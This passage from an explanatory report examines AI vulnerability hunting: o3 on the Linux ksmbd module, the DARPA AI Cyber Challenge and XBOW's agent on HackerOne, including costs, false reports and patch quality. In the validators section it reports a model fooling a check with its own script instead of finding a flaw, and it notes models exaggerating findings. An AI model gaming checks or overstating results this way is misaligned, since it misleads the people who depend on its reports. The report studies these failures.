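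The kernel's developers fixed the logoff flaw, and OSV's *ksmbd* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, appeared two days before Heelan's post. It is unclear how dangerous the flaw is. Red Hat lists three severity scores for it, from 4.7 to 8.8 out of 10. The highest is based on an attacker reaching the flaw over the network and taking control, while Red Hat's own score is based on local access and nothing worse than a crash. According to o3's report, an attacker could run code in the kernel, but Heelan described neither an exploit nor an input that triggered the flaw.

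The fix shows that a public model could describe a real, unknown flaw of this difficulty just by reading code, but one researcher's uncontrolled experiment is not enough to establish how often o3 would do so elsewhere. Heelan reported results for one known flaw in one part of the kernel and left his other ksmbd flaws for a later post. He had also deleted the code file before writing up the test and had to regenerate it, so a repeat might give slightly different counts.

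### The arithmetic of repeated runs

If one run finds a flaw with probability p, it misses with probability 1 − p. All of n independent runs miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The rates in Heelan's tests give these results:

| Chance of success in one run | 10 runs | 50 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (o3, 3,300 lines) | 57% | 98% | over 99.9% |
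| 3% (Sonnet 3.7, 3,300 lines) | 26% | 78% | 95% |
| 1% (o3, 12,000 lines) | 10% | 39% | 63% |

Someone who asked o3 once would most likely have heard that the code was fine, but asking 50 times would almost certainly have produced a correct description of the flaw. Repetition can also hide a difference between models. With 100 runs each, o3 and Sonnet 3.7 would both be very likely to find the known flaw, even if o3's chance of finding it in a single run was more than twice as high.

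These percentages are imprecise. Eight successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 3.5% to 15%, which puts the chance of at least one success in ten runs between 30% and 81%. Heelan did not say how many runs reported the new flaw. Willison, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, a blog entry about Heelan's post, put it at one run in 100. A Telegram message archived by CIRCL (2025), a computer security centre in Luxembourg, put it at about one in 50.

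The formula also applies to one flaw at a time. If a model never recognises a certain flaw, p is zero and no number of runs will help. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran each of 24 combinations of model and supporting software twice on a working program whose flaws were not yet public. On average, one run found 68% to 91% of what the same model found in two, so a second run helped. All the models together found 265 confirmed security problems, but the best pair of runs found only 60% of them. One problem in seven turned up with only one model, so adding a different model can find problems that repetition misses.

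Running a weak model repeatedly can make it competitive with a strong one. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten runs of the small model gpt-5-mini on the image library Pillow together covered 97% to 99% of what each stronger model reported in a single run. Each gpt-5-mini run cost about $161, so ten cost more than one $900 run of GPT-5.5. The researchers did not confirm these findings by running the code, so some may be false.

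### The cost of reading the reports

Further runs also add false reports, which keep accumulating after the chance of success has levelled off. At the rates in Heelan's smaller test, 50 runs would produce about four correct reports and 14 false ones, and someone would have to tell them apart. Taking the majority answer would not help, because most runs reported no bug.

The larger test had a much worse ratio of signal to noise, which Heelan put at about 1 to 50. Tencent's developers needed 10 to 20 minutes per alarm. At that rate, 50 false reports would take between 8 and 17 hours to check, and claims about the timing of kernel threads probably take longer. Two or three days of reading for one new flaw is worthwhile for a specialist whose job is to find kernel flaws, but not for a volunteer who receives such reports from strangers. Heelan doubted that he would have read every report closely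 enough to spot the better repair.

In *SoK*, a review of what language models can do in vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) credit a system with a level of ability only if most of its reported results are correct. Heelan's experiment fell well below that standard, since only about one report in five was correct in the smaller test and one in 50 in the larger. His experience was fairly typical of the time. According to *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, on the security blog nebelwelt, asking a chatbot for the bugs in a given file sometimes worked very well in 2025 but mostly produced useless reports.

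Readers can see this cost because Heelan was open about his failures. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, an essay about a later experiment in which models wrote exploits, he urged AI companies to be similarly open and publish how much computing they had spent on hard targets, even if they found nothing.

### How much the expert contributed

One fair objection is that Heelan did much of the work. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) lists what he supplied: a selected part of the code, the class of flaw to look for, an overview of the module and a description of the likely attackers. He also recognised the right answer. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that he knew this code very well and so could sort the reports far better than most people.

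Choosing the code to search is the easiest part to automate. A program can list ksmbd's handlers and collect the functions each one calls, and the larger test needed even less selection. A program could also repeat the search for each common class of flaw, though each class would add more runs and false reports.

Recognising the correct report is harder. Another commenter replied that the kernel already has a detector for memory errors, so an agent could send inputs to ksmbd until the detector confirmed the flaw. This would remove most of the reading. The logoff flaw would be harder to confirm this way than a simple one, because a correct input triggers it only if the timing of the two threads also lines up, so the agent might have to try many times.

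Later searches of the kernel automated more of this work. *getting llms drunk to find remote linux kernel oob writes* describes how a team of agents with an automatic verifier found two more ksmbd flaws open to remote attack, both simple writes past the end of a buffer. The verifier had to be separate from the models because every leading model eventually produced exaggerated findings.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, did without Heelan's careful selection. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (Lynch, 2026) describes how his short script went through every file in the kernel and asked the agent Claude Code to find a vulnerability, giving that file as a hint but not naming a class of flaw. Lynch counted five resulting flaws that Carlini had fixed or reported, including a use-after-free in ksmbd. Carlini used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, working as an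 agent, so his results do not show that o3 could have succeeded with as little help. Checking the results still took a person's time, and Carlini had not reported several hundred more crashes to the kernel's developers because he had not had time to check them.

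## Competition: the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. Entrants built cyber reasoning systems for open-source software. The organisers planted most of the flaws, so they could count how many of those the systems missed. Nobody can do the same for Big Sleep and o3, because the total number of flaws in SQLite and the Linux kernel is unknown. The semifinal in August 2024 cut the field from 42 teams to seven, and DARPA announced the winner of the final on 8 August 2025.

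The most detailed account of the final is *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). Its authors had the official results database and the code of all seven systems, and they spoke to every team. About half of the 21 authors belonged to Team Atlanta, which won, and others belonged to two more finalists or to Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the contest for DARPA. Part of the funding was a gift from Team Atlanta. These ties could bias the explanations of why rival systems failed, although the authors also report failures of Team Atlanta's own system. The ties are less of a concern for the counts, which come from the official database.

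### The semifinal and a real flaw in SQLite

In the semifinal, each system had four hours and $100 of model calls per challenge, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025). The organisers had planted 59 flaws in five programs. The systems found 22 of them and patched 15.

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, also found a flaw that nobody had planted, which later led Google to try Big Sleep on SQLite. The team's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* explains the flaw. SQLite's text-search module accepts options in pairs, a name followed by a value. If a user gave a name without a value, the program tried to read the value from one place past the end of the list. SQLite had reserved more memory than the list needed and filled it with zeros, so the program read an empty address there and crashed when it tried to use it.

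The team admitted that human researchers might consider the bug trivial, and did not say whether a language model or a fuzzer had produced the crashing input. The discovery earned no points because the semifinal counted only planted flaws.

In about 15 minutes, Atlantis also wrote a patch that checks whether a value exists before reading it. For comparison, the team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the crash log and the faulty function and asked once for a fix. The model's patch stopped the crash, but the code still read past the end of the list. SQLite's developers first wrote a fix that also changed two similar functions, which already had the necessary check. They later replaced that fix with a simpler test that the number of items is even.

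### The rules of the final

The final ran for about 143 hours in seven phases. Teams could not intervene once they had installed their systems on the cloud servers, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on Team Atlanta's patching software. During the rounds, the systems could access only approved language models and the resources needed to build them over the internet, according to the team's technical report, *ATLANTIS* (2025). Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on models.

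The scored part consisted of 48 challenges based on 24 real C and Java projects. The projects included the download tool curl, the PDF library PDFBox and the network traffic inspector Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines of code. In 16 challenges the system had to search a whole program. In the other 32 it also received a recent change to the code and had to look for flaws introduced by that change. Eight of those changes contained no planted flaw and were included only so that systems could look for real ones.

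The scored challenges contained 63 known flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organisers modelled most of them on past vulnerabilities but wrote them by hand, so that the answers could not be in any language model's training data. A few were real flaws discovered during the preparations, but DARPA counts all 63 as synthetic.

The organisers also supplied the fuzz targets, so the systems did not have to do this difficult part of the work. At OSS-Fuzz, a new fuzz target alone had been enough to expose the OpenSSL flaw.

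A system could earn points in four ways:

| Submission | Points | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 | An input that makes the program fail, for example by crashing |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | A fix that removes the flaw and keeps the program working |
| Report check | 0.5 to 1 | A correct verdict on whether a static analysis report describes a real flaw |
| Bundle | −7 to 7 | A correct grouping of the proof, patch and report check for one flaw |

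The organisers set these weights by how much of a developer's time each item would save, or waste if it was wrong. A submission made at the last minute earned half as much as an immediate one. The organisers also multiplied a team's points on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of its submissions that were correct. A team lost 13% of its points if 40% of its submissions were correct, and almost none if 90% were.

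Proofs of vulnerability accounted for about 29% of all points in the final, so the scores mainly measure how well the systems repaired software and organised their findings.

The report checks were worth few points, but they tested whether a system could tell a true report from a false one, which Heelan had needed his own expertise to do. The organisers sent out 13 reports, eight of them valid. 42-b3yond-6ug and Shellphish relied mainly on a language model's judgement and got ten and nine right, respectively. A system that always answered "valid" would have got eight. Three other teams preferred to wait for a crash that matched the report. This was usually more reliable, but it could not show that a report was false.

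### Fuzzers and language models in the three leading systems

All seven teams ran many fuzzers in parallel. They differed in how much of the search they gave to language models.

Team Atlanta's Atlantis was a group of separate systems. The one for C code relied on a heavily modified fuzzer and used models mainly to write starting inputs and vary them. A second system, for both C and Java, used a simpler fuzzer and gave the models more work, such as determining what format a program expects. It also had agents that read the code and wrote crashing inputs. A third system handled only Java. The team made these systems different so that a failure in one would not stop the others. It took the same approach to patching, using eight agents with different designs. On the team's tasks, the small model GPT-4o mini often did better than larger ones, possibly because it was "small enough to avoid overthinking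 simple fixes".

Trail of Bits, a New York security company, came second with Buttercup. Fuzzers did much of the searching, and a language model wrote short Python programs to give them inputs in difficult formats, such as database queries. The company's engineers divided the work into fixed steps and used mid-priced models, because they believed a well-defined step did not need an expensive one.

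Theori, a company with researchers in the United States and South Korea, came third with RoboDuck, which relied mainly on language models. A static analysis tool and language models flagged many suspected flaws, and other models selected the plausible ones. One agent then worked out how to make the program reach the suspicious code, and another wrote the input to trigger the flaw. Theori (2025) described its system as the only one that could find and prove a flaw without fuzzing. RoboDuck still ran fuzzers alongside the agents, using the agents' failed attempts as starting points.

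Buttercup and RoboDuck earned almost the same number of points for proofs, 52.4 and 54.3. Buttercup did better on C and RoboDuck on Java. The comparison is rough because both systems stalled partway through the final, but the pattern fits what Zhang and colleagues later found about the limits of fuzzing.

### 54 flaws out of 70, or out of 63

DARPA first reported that the seven systems had together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). It later corrected the number of planted flaws to 63, which raised the shares to 86% and 68%, and added a note to its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA did not say which seven flaws it had removed, but some may have been in five further challenges that had no fuzz targets and did not count towards the score.

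Both sets of figures are still in circulation. A DARPA podcast uses the old total of 70. The corrected announcement describes the 68% patched as a share of the flaws "identified", but it is a share of all 63 flaws. The systems patched 80% of the 54 flaws they found.

DARPA set these results beside the semifinal's 37% found and 25% patched as a sign of how far the technology had advanced. The systems had surely improved. Their builders had another year and newer models, and the average time to produce a patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes. But the two rounds were different tests:

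- In the final, the model budget averaged about $940 for each of the 53 challenges, compared with $100 in the semifinal, and the systems had more time.
- The semifinal included the Linux kernel, which the organisers dropped from the final, as lkmidas (2025), a participant, recalled.
- A system's patch counted in the semifinal only if the same system had also proved the flaw. In the final, the organisers tested patches against every team's proofs.
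- All the projects in the final came in the standard OSS-Fuzz format, and the teams had three unscored practice rounds.

The planted flaws were also different, and nobody ran the 2024 systems on the 2025 challenges, so the rise from 37% to 86% can't be used to measure how fast the systems improved.

The systems also found real flaws in the final. DARPA announced 18, six in C and 12 in Java, and 11 patches, all for the Java flaws. Maintainers had already found and fixed one of the C flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. They did not explain the increase, which may reflect a longer look at the data. Every team found at least one real flaw. The systems could therefore find flaws that had not been written for a contest, but the organisers withheld the details while maintainers worked on fixes, so outsiders could not judge how serious the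 flaws were.

### What plain fuzzing could have found

Fuzzers can find flaws without AI, so the count of 54 does not show how much the language models contributed. To estimate this, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the same challenges. They ran each fuzz target that led to a planted flaw on 16 processor cores for up to six hours, repeated the experiment three times and combined the results. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws.

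The contest systems found 54 flaws. The baseline, plain fuzzing, is a method much older than language models, and it could find 32 of these but missed the other 22. The totals also imply that plain fuzzing could find two flaws that every contest system missed, and that neither found another seven.

The fuzzers found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only four of the 23 in Java. Java programs in the contest often expected inputs with a complex structure, and many of the Java flaws made a program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly. The contest systems found 14 of the Java flaws that fuzzing missed. *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, by the competitor Team Atlanta, reports that the team realised early on that running more copies of Jazzer, the standard Java fuzzer, would not produce the inputs that the hard flaws required.

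Of the 22 flaws that the fuzzers could not reach, 15 were in challenges where the system was given a code change. The changes with planted flaws were at most about 1,400 lines long, so a model could read one closely and write an input aimed at it. Big Sleep had started from code changes for much the same reason. Other flaws needed an input in a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded form. In others, the program decoded or decompressed the input before it reached the faulty code. A fuzzer's random alterations usually break such an input, but a model can read the code and work backwards to an input that decodes correctly.

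No system solved either of two flaws in curl that required several steps of encryption or similar arithmetic, where a model's small errors add up. In PDFBox, one flaw that made the program hang hid two others because the fuzzers kept hitting it and never got past it.

It is reasonable to credit the language models with most of the 22, since three teams had little beyond basic fuzzers and models, and all three found flaws that the baseline missed. The evidence is indirect, though, because Zhang and colleagues did not test any system with its models switched off. The baseline is also only approximate. It ran only on fuzz targets known to lead to a flaw, which gave it an advantage over the contestants, but longer runs or better starting inputs might have found more.

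### Why reliability decided the ranking

Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system which reliably applied plain fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three. Most of the differences in score came from systems breaking down. The official results show how loosely the ranking followed the ability to find flaws:

| Team | Final score | Points from proofs | Correct patches | Spent on models |
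|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 31 of 37 | $29,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 19 of 24 | $21,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 20 of 63 | $11,500 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 14 of 60 | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 11 of 11 | $2,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 3 of 4 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 1 of 3 | $600 |

Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive early on and then almost stopped scoring. The likely cause was a Wireshark challenge whose compiled files took up about a terabyte, enough to fill the disks of a system that did not manage its storage carefully. Lacrosse's central scheduling computer ran out of memory and never recovered. Atlantis scored in all seven phases, although it silently failed on every challenge from one Java project.

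Team Atlanta also nearly failed. To avoid altering the fuzz targets, its system, Atlantis, skipped patches for any file with "fuzz" in its path. Hours before the deadline, the team discovered that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the name of every project in the integration test, which meant Atlantis would have patched nothing.

Teams also lost flaws they had found because of small differences between their own checks and the organisers'. One flaw in systemd, the software that starts most Linux systems, crashed the program only the second time it processed the input. The organisers ran each proof 100 times, but some teams' systems tested a valid proof of this flaw only once, detected no crash and discarded it.

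Trail of Bits finished second because its submissions were more accurate than Theori's. Theori had more points before the accuracy multiplier, but it lost 16.3 points after submitting many wrong patches and finished 8.7 behind. Part of the reason was that Theori gambled on patches without a proof. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), written from interviews before the results came out, describes how Theori allowed itself up to two such patches for every patch with a proof.

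The 42-b3yond-6ug team's result shows that the final ranking can be misleading. The team earned the second-most points for proofs with a system built mainly on traditional fuzzing, which used models only for supporting jobs such as writing starting inputs. It finished sixth because a bug in its submission software lost it most of its patch points. Zhang and colleagues observed that teams which spent more on models generally placed higher, but this is weak evidence that models caused the higher placements. A system stops spending when it crashes, and patching, which was worth the most points, relied on models far more than fuzzing did.

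### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

To pass an automatic check, a patched program must compile, no longer crash on the input that used to crash it, and still pass the project's own tests. Team Atlanta described patches that pass such a check as only "likely correct". In Java, for example, a patch could stop the crash without fixing the flaw by wrapping the whole program in code that catches every error.

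Zhang and colleagues measured how often experts reject patches that pass every automatic test. They gave a proof and a crash report for each of the 63 flaws to two patching agents, Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Code and a minimal agent taken from Atlantis. Two experts then reviewed the patches that had passed the tests. They rejected 26 of 57 from the minimal agent (46%) and 20 of 53 from Claude Code (38%).

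Some patches treated only the symptom. For a flaw that made PDFBox loop forever, a common fix capped the number of repetitions without correcting the condition that should have ended the loop. Other patches changed what the program did. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave pixels at the edge of the picture the wrong colours. Another removed a line that released memory, so the program's memory use slowly grew.

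The best contest systems did better. Around 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. Shellphish ran a fuzzer on each repaired program for five minutes before submitting a patch. None of its patches were wrong, but it submitted only 11. Teams with higher accuracy generally tested each patch against several crashing inputs, fuzzed the patched program or asked a model to criticise the patch.

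In the same experiment, the two agents' model calls cost about $340, while human review of their 110 patches took two working weeks, or roughly 45 minutes per patch. A maintainer who accepts automatic patches has to do this review or risk replacing a known flaw with an unknown one.

### What the $152 figure counts

DARPA gave the average cost as about $152 per "competition task" and compared it with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the award ceremony slides by programme manager Andrew Carney, defines the figure as the cost of one success, which could be a proof, a patch, a report check or a bundle. It is therefore not the cost of finding one flaw, although the comparison with bounties suggests that it is. A single flaw could produce all four kinds of success for each of seven teams.

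The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. At DARPA's figure of $152 per success, that implies about 2,360 successes. But after removing duplicates, Zhang and colleagues list about 590 submissions, of which roughly 430 were correct. DARPA did not publish how it calculated its figure, but it probably counted duplicates. Lacrosse's system alone sent more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw, which would account for about half of the 2,360.

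The same $359,000 works out to about $6,600 for each of the 54 distinct planted flaws the systems found, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 they patched. These are the better figures for the contest as a whole, but they overstate what a single user would pay, because seven systems searched the same code. Trail of Bits (2025) found 28 flaws for $39,600, or about $1,400 each, including the cost of patching.

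All these figures leave out the cost of building the systems. Each finalist received $2 million for development in the year before the final, and the prizes in both rounds came from a $30.5 million pool, according to the Open Source Security Foundation. The figures also depend on the organisers having planted flaws to find. Dividing the whole $359,000 by the 25 real flaws gives about $14,400 each, although much of that money went on planted flaws and patches.

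### From proofs to attacks

Unlike the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, the AI Cyber Challenge did not require teams to produce exploits. Teams usually proved a memory-safety flaw in C by crashing the program, which is still well short of a working attack. Proofs for some of the Java flaws came closer. In a command injection flaw, for example, an outsider's input can reach the function that runs system commands, so most of the attack is already done. The results are therefore good evidence that automatic systems could carry out the first stage of an attack in 2025, but little evidence of how often they could have completed one.

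In other ways the contest made the task harder than an attacker's. An attacker doesn't have to write patches, can restart a system that has filled its disk, and loses only the time spent testing a wrong answer. The challenges built around code changes also resemble an opportunity real attackers have, since anyone can watch an open-source project's changes as its developers publish them. But the organisers had guaranteed that most of those changes contained a flaw, and had supplied a fuzz target that led to it.

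DARPA required all seven finalists to release their systems as open-source software, and four did so on the day of the awards. Zhang and colleagues say one risk of such work is that people could adapt these systems to produce exploits automatically. Atlantis needed a large cloud installation, but Trail of Bits published a version of Buttercup that works on a laptop.

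## Marketplace record: XBOW and other agents on HackerOne

On HackerOne, AI agents compete with thousands of people to find flaws in companies' live websites, and the companies decide which reports are valid. In the AI Cyber Challenge, by contrast, the organisers chose the software and planted most of the flaws. In June 2025 the start-up XBOW announced that its agent had taken first place in HackerOne's US ranking. It also published the outcomes of the agent's reports, including the reports that companies rejected.

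### How HackerOne works

An organisation that opens a programme on HackerOne lists the websites and apps that outsiders may test and the kinds of flaw it wants reported. Bug bounty programmes pay for valid reports, while vulnerability disclosure programmes accept reports without paying for them. Bounties totalled $81 million in the year to June 2025 and averaged $1,090, according to HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025).

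The organisation or HackerOne's staff then triage each report, checking whether the flaw is real. HackerOne's *Report States* defines the possible verdicts. A "triaged" report describes a confirmed flaw that the organisation still has to fix, and a "resolved" report describes one it has fixed. A "duplicate" report repeats something the organisation already knew. An "informative" report is accurate but needs no action, often because the programme's rules exclude that kind of flaw. "Not applicable" means the report did not demonstrate a valid flaw.

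HackerOne ranks its users by reputation, a score that changes as their reports are judged. Under the current rules, set out in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a triaged or resolved report earns 7 points. A duplicate of a flaw that the organisation later fixes usually earns 2, and an informative report earns none. Users lose 5 points for a report judged not applicable unless they withdraw it first. A bounty adds between 10 and 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's other bounties.

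### What first place measures

The scoring favours volume. Someone who finds an exceptionally serious flaw and wins one of a programme's largest bounties gets 57 points, while nine routine reports to programmes that pay nothing can earn 63. Invalid reports lose points, but the difficulty of finding a flaw doesn't directly affect the score.

The score also does not measure earnings. A $500 bounty from a programme that pays $300 on average earns more points than a $5,000 bounty from one that averages $8,000.

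HackerOne also has many rankings. According to its *Leaderboards*, users can filter them by period, by country and by whether the programmes pay, and people appear in a country's ranking only if they have chosen that country in their profile. In the Hacker News discussion *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne*, one reader could not find the claimed first place on XBOW's profile. Another found it by selecting the United States and the second quarter of 2025.

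In February 2025, Prins wrote in *Welcome, Hackbots* that XBOW had already placed 11th in the US with 65 reports after about three months on the platform. A high national rank therefore did not require an enormous number of reports. In August, XBOW's head of security, Waisman, wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne* (2025) that the agent had also come first worldwide for the second quarter. He considered this proof that AI could "perform at the highest level of security research". The ranking can't support that claim, because a large number of simple findings can put someone at the top.

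### Choosing targets and attacking from outside

XBOW calls its agent an autonomous penetration tester. A penetration test is a simulated attack that an organisation allows to find its own weaknesses. The company had first tried the agent on hacking puzzles, then on a benchmark of 104 tasks, and then on open-source web applications, where it could read the source code, as Big Sleep and o3 had done. On HackerOne it had no source code and had to work out from a website's responses how the software behind it might fail.

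HackerOne's programmes cover hundreds of thousands of possible targets, too many for a start-up to test. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how the company chose among them. Language models and staff read the programmes' rules and made a few mistakes. One programme removed XBOW because its rules did not allow automatic scanners. Other software then scored each website on signs that it might be worth attacking, such as login forms, the number of reachable pages and the technology in use. Large companies often run several copies of the same site with the same flaws, so XBOW compared the sites' text and screenshots and grouped similar ones.

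In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, said that a person gives the agent a web address and perhaps login details, and the agent then carries out the attack alone. Each task has a time limit. If the agent needs more than 100 attempts, engineers take this as a sign that it needs adjusting.

XBOW wrote that its agent "requires no human input", but HackerOne's rules did not yet allow AI agents to operate fully autonomously. A human expert had to investigate and confirm every finding before submission, so XBOW's security staff reviewed all of the agent's reports. The company did not say how many findings they rejected or how long the work took. Google omitted the same information from its account of Big Sleep, but the omission matters more here because XBOW's staff had over a thousand reports to check.

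### Validators

Before a finding reached the staff, it had to pass a validator, an automatic check that the flaw was real. XBOW researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt explained the need for one with a medical example. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test for it is right 99% of the time, testing 10,000 people will probably flag the one who is ill, but also about 100 who are healthy. Only about 1% of positive results are right. Vulnerabilities are rare too, so even a model that is good at judging them would produce mostly false reports.

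Giving the model tools does not solve this. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025), slides from the Black Hat security conference, describes an agent that misplaced a quotation mark in a command, read the password file on its own machine, and mistook it for the server's.

XBOW's solution was to ask the model for evidence and have ordinary software check it. For example, if the agent reports that it can slip commands into a website's database, it has to supply two requests that should make the database pause for different lengths of time. The validator sends both and measures the delays. According to the company's June account, some validators also used a language model.

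The most reliable check uses a canary, a long random string hidden where no outsider should be able to read it. If the agent returns the string, it must have got in. Planting a canary requires the target's cooperation, which a bounty hunter attacking a company's live website doesn't have, so on HackerOne XBOW needed checks that worked entirely from outside. These were dependable for a few kinds of flaw, but for others, such as those that let an attacker read a server's private files, XBOW used rougher checks that let through somewhat more false positives.

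The model sometimes satisfied a validator without finding a flaw. One validator opened a web address supplied by the model and waited for a certain message to pop up, but it didn't check that the address led to the target's website. The model supplied an address that was a small script, which displayed the message without involving the target. Dolan-Gavitt remarked that cheating is easier than finding a zero-day. Canaries are harder to cheat because the model can't guess a long random string.

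Even a canary does not show whether the owner intended the behaviour. The software on a home storage device may deliberately let its user read every file, and a validator would wrongly count this as a break-in. Flaws that depend on a website's own rules, such as which customer may open which invoice, are even harder to validate because the validator has to account for those rules.

### What happened to nearly 1,060 reports

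By late June 2025 XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. The outcomes it listed add up to 1,044:

| Outcome | Reports | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | The organisation confirmed and fixed the flaw |
| Triaged | 303 | The organisation confirmed the flaw but had not fixed it |
| Pending | 125 | HackerOne's staff had confirmed the flaw, and the organisation had yet to decide |
| New | 33 | Nobody had checked the report yet |
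| Duplicate | 208 | The organisation already knew of the flaw |
| Informative | 209 | The report was accurate but needed no action |
| Not applicable | 36 | The report did not demonstrate a valid flaw |

Organisations had therefore accepted 433 reports, about 41% of those submitted. The company's own figures contradict its statement in the same announcement that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" as a real security issue they could act on.

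The 41% makes the agent look worse than it was, however, because 158 reports were still waiting for a decision. Organisations accepted 49% of the 886 reports that had received one. Another 23% were duplicates, most of which were probably real flaws that someone else had reported first. Only 4% were not applicable, and XBOW's staff had withdrawn most of those. This fits de Moor's statement to CyberScoop that the false-positive rate was between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of flaw. But the result reflects the work of the agent, the validators and the staff together, since the staff had already removed reports they recognised as false.

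The informative reports failed in a different way. XBOW explained that many of them went to programmes whose rules excluded either certain types of attack or flaws in other companies' products. A person who had read the rules carefully might not have sent them. The flaws were real, but someone at the receiving end still had to spend time on each report.

XBOW also listed severity ratings for the previous 90 days: 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. These total 885, more than twice the number of accepted reports, so at least half of the ratings must belong to reports that organisations had rejected or not yet decided on. The list does not show how many of the critical flaws organisations accepted.

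### Cross-site scripting

HackerOne's data suggest that most of the accepted reports concerned one type of flaw, cross-site scripting. It occurs when a website puts a visitor's text into a page without making sure that browsers will treat it as text. If the text contains code, the browser runs it as though the website had written it. For example, an attacker might hide code in a link to a shop's search page. If a logged-in customer follows the link, their browser runs the code, which may be able to read the customer's details or place orders in their name.

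The damage can be serious, but the code runs in the visitor's browser, so it doesn't by itself give the attacker control of the website's server. A validator can also confirm the flaw easily, without help from the target, by opening the page in a browser and checking whether a harmless piece of test code runs.

Williams reports in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* that 78% of the valid findings from autonomous agents on HackerOne were cross-site scripting. Across the whole platform, the share was 16% (13,197 of 84,900 valid reports). The company's figures imply that organisations paid about $635 per valid report of cross-site scripting, compared with about $1,265 for flaws that let a user open someone else's records by changing a reference number, a type that validators handle badly.

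XBOW's own summary gives a different impression. It lists nine or more types of flaw, several of which can give an attacker control of a server, but not how common each one was.

### Matching XBOW's record to HackerOne's data

XBOW appears to account for nearly all agent submissions on HackerOne. Williams counted more than 1,100 submissions from agents in HackerOne's reporting year, which ended in June 2025. HackerOne (2025) counted more than 560 of them as valid, and its annual report gives the valid share as 49%, which implies about 1,140 submissions in total. If these include the nearly 1,060 from XBOW, all other agents together sent about 80.

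The counts of valid reports match less closely. Even if all 80 of the others' reports were valid, adding them to XBOW's 433 gives 513, about 50 short of HackerOne's total. Organisations probably accepted some of XBOW's 158 undecided reports after June, but outsiders cannot confirm this because HackerOne did not publish separate figures for each agent. Its annual report also mentions a five-month review of agents but does not make clear whether the totals come from that review or from the whole year.

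If the two sets of figures cover the same reports, cross-site scripting made up between 74% and 91% of XBOW's valid reports. About 437 of all the agents' valid reports were of this type, and at most 80 of those came from agents other than XBOW. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* (2026), an essay by a former security researcher who is building a company in the same field, repeats a colleague's finding that cross-site scripting earned 90% of XBOW's score. That second-hand figure is within the range.

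Other published totals cannot be reconciled. XBOW's announcement says the agent reported "thousands of validated vulnerabilities", but its detailed count is under 1,060. *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, published by NYU, where Dolan-Gavitt teaches, gives a total of 285. Neither source explains what it counted.

The lack of canaries may partly explain why so many of XBOW's HackerOne reports were for cross-site scripting. In a separate search of open-source web applications, XBOW had the source code and could plant canaries before attacking. Cross-site scripting made up 52% of the 174 flaws it reported from that search, and flaws that let an outsider read files or run commands on the server were more prominent than on HackerOne. The comparison is rough because the targets were different, but it suggests that the HackerOne record partly reflects what XBOW could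 verify from outside, as well as what its agent could find.

The agents' contribution was also small, with 560 valid reports making up about 0.7% of the platform's total for the year. Other developers, including the Portuguese company Ethiack, had their own agents or AI tools. PropertyGPT, which describes one such tool, reported 12 zero-days and $8,256 in bounties.

### Easy targets and low earnings

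One commenter on Hacker News called HackerOne a "numbers game". Most programmes pay little and don't attract the best researchers, so an agent that tests many of them will find flaws that nobody skilled has looked for. Results varied widely between programmes. Another commenter counted 22 valid reports among 24 closed ones at Walt Disney, but only 3 among 43 at AT&T.

A third suggested that the difference was due to bounties. Disney pays none, whereas AT&T pays up to $5,000, so people had probably already found AT&T's easier flaws. Someone else replied that AT&T's programme covers fewer websites and excludes more kinds of report. Both explanations are plausible, and either would mean that the overall 41% depends heavily on which programmes XBOW chose.

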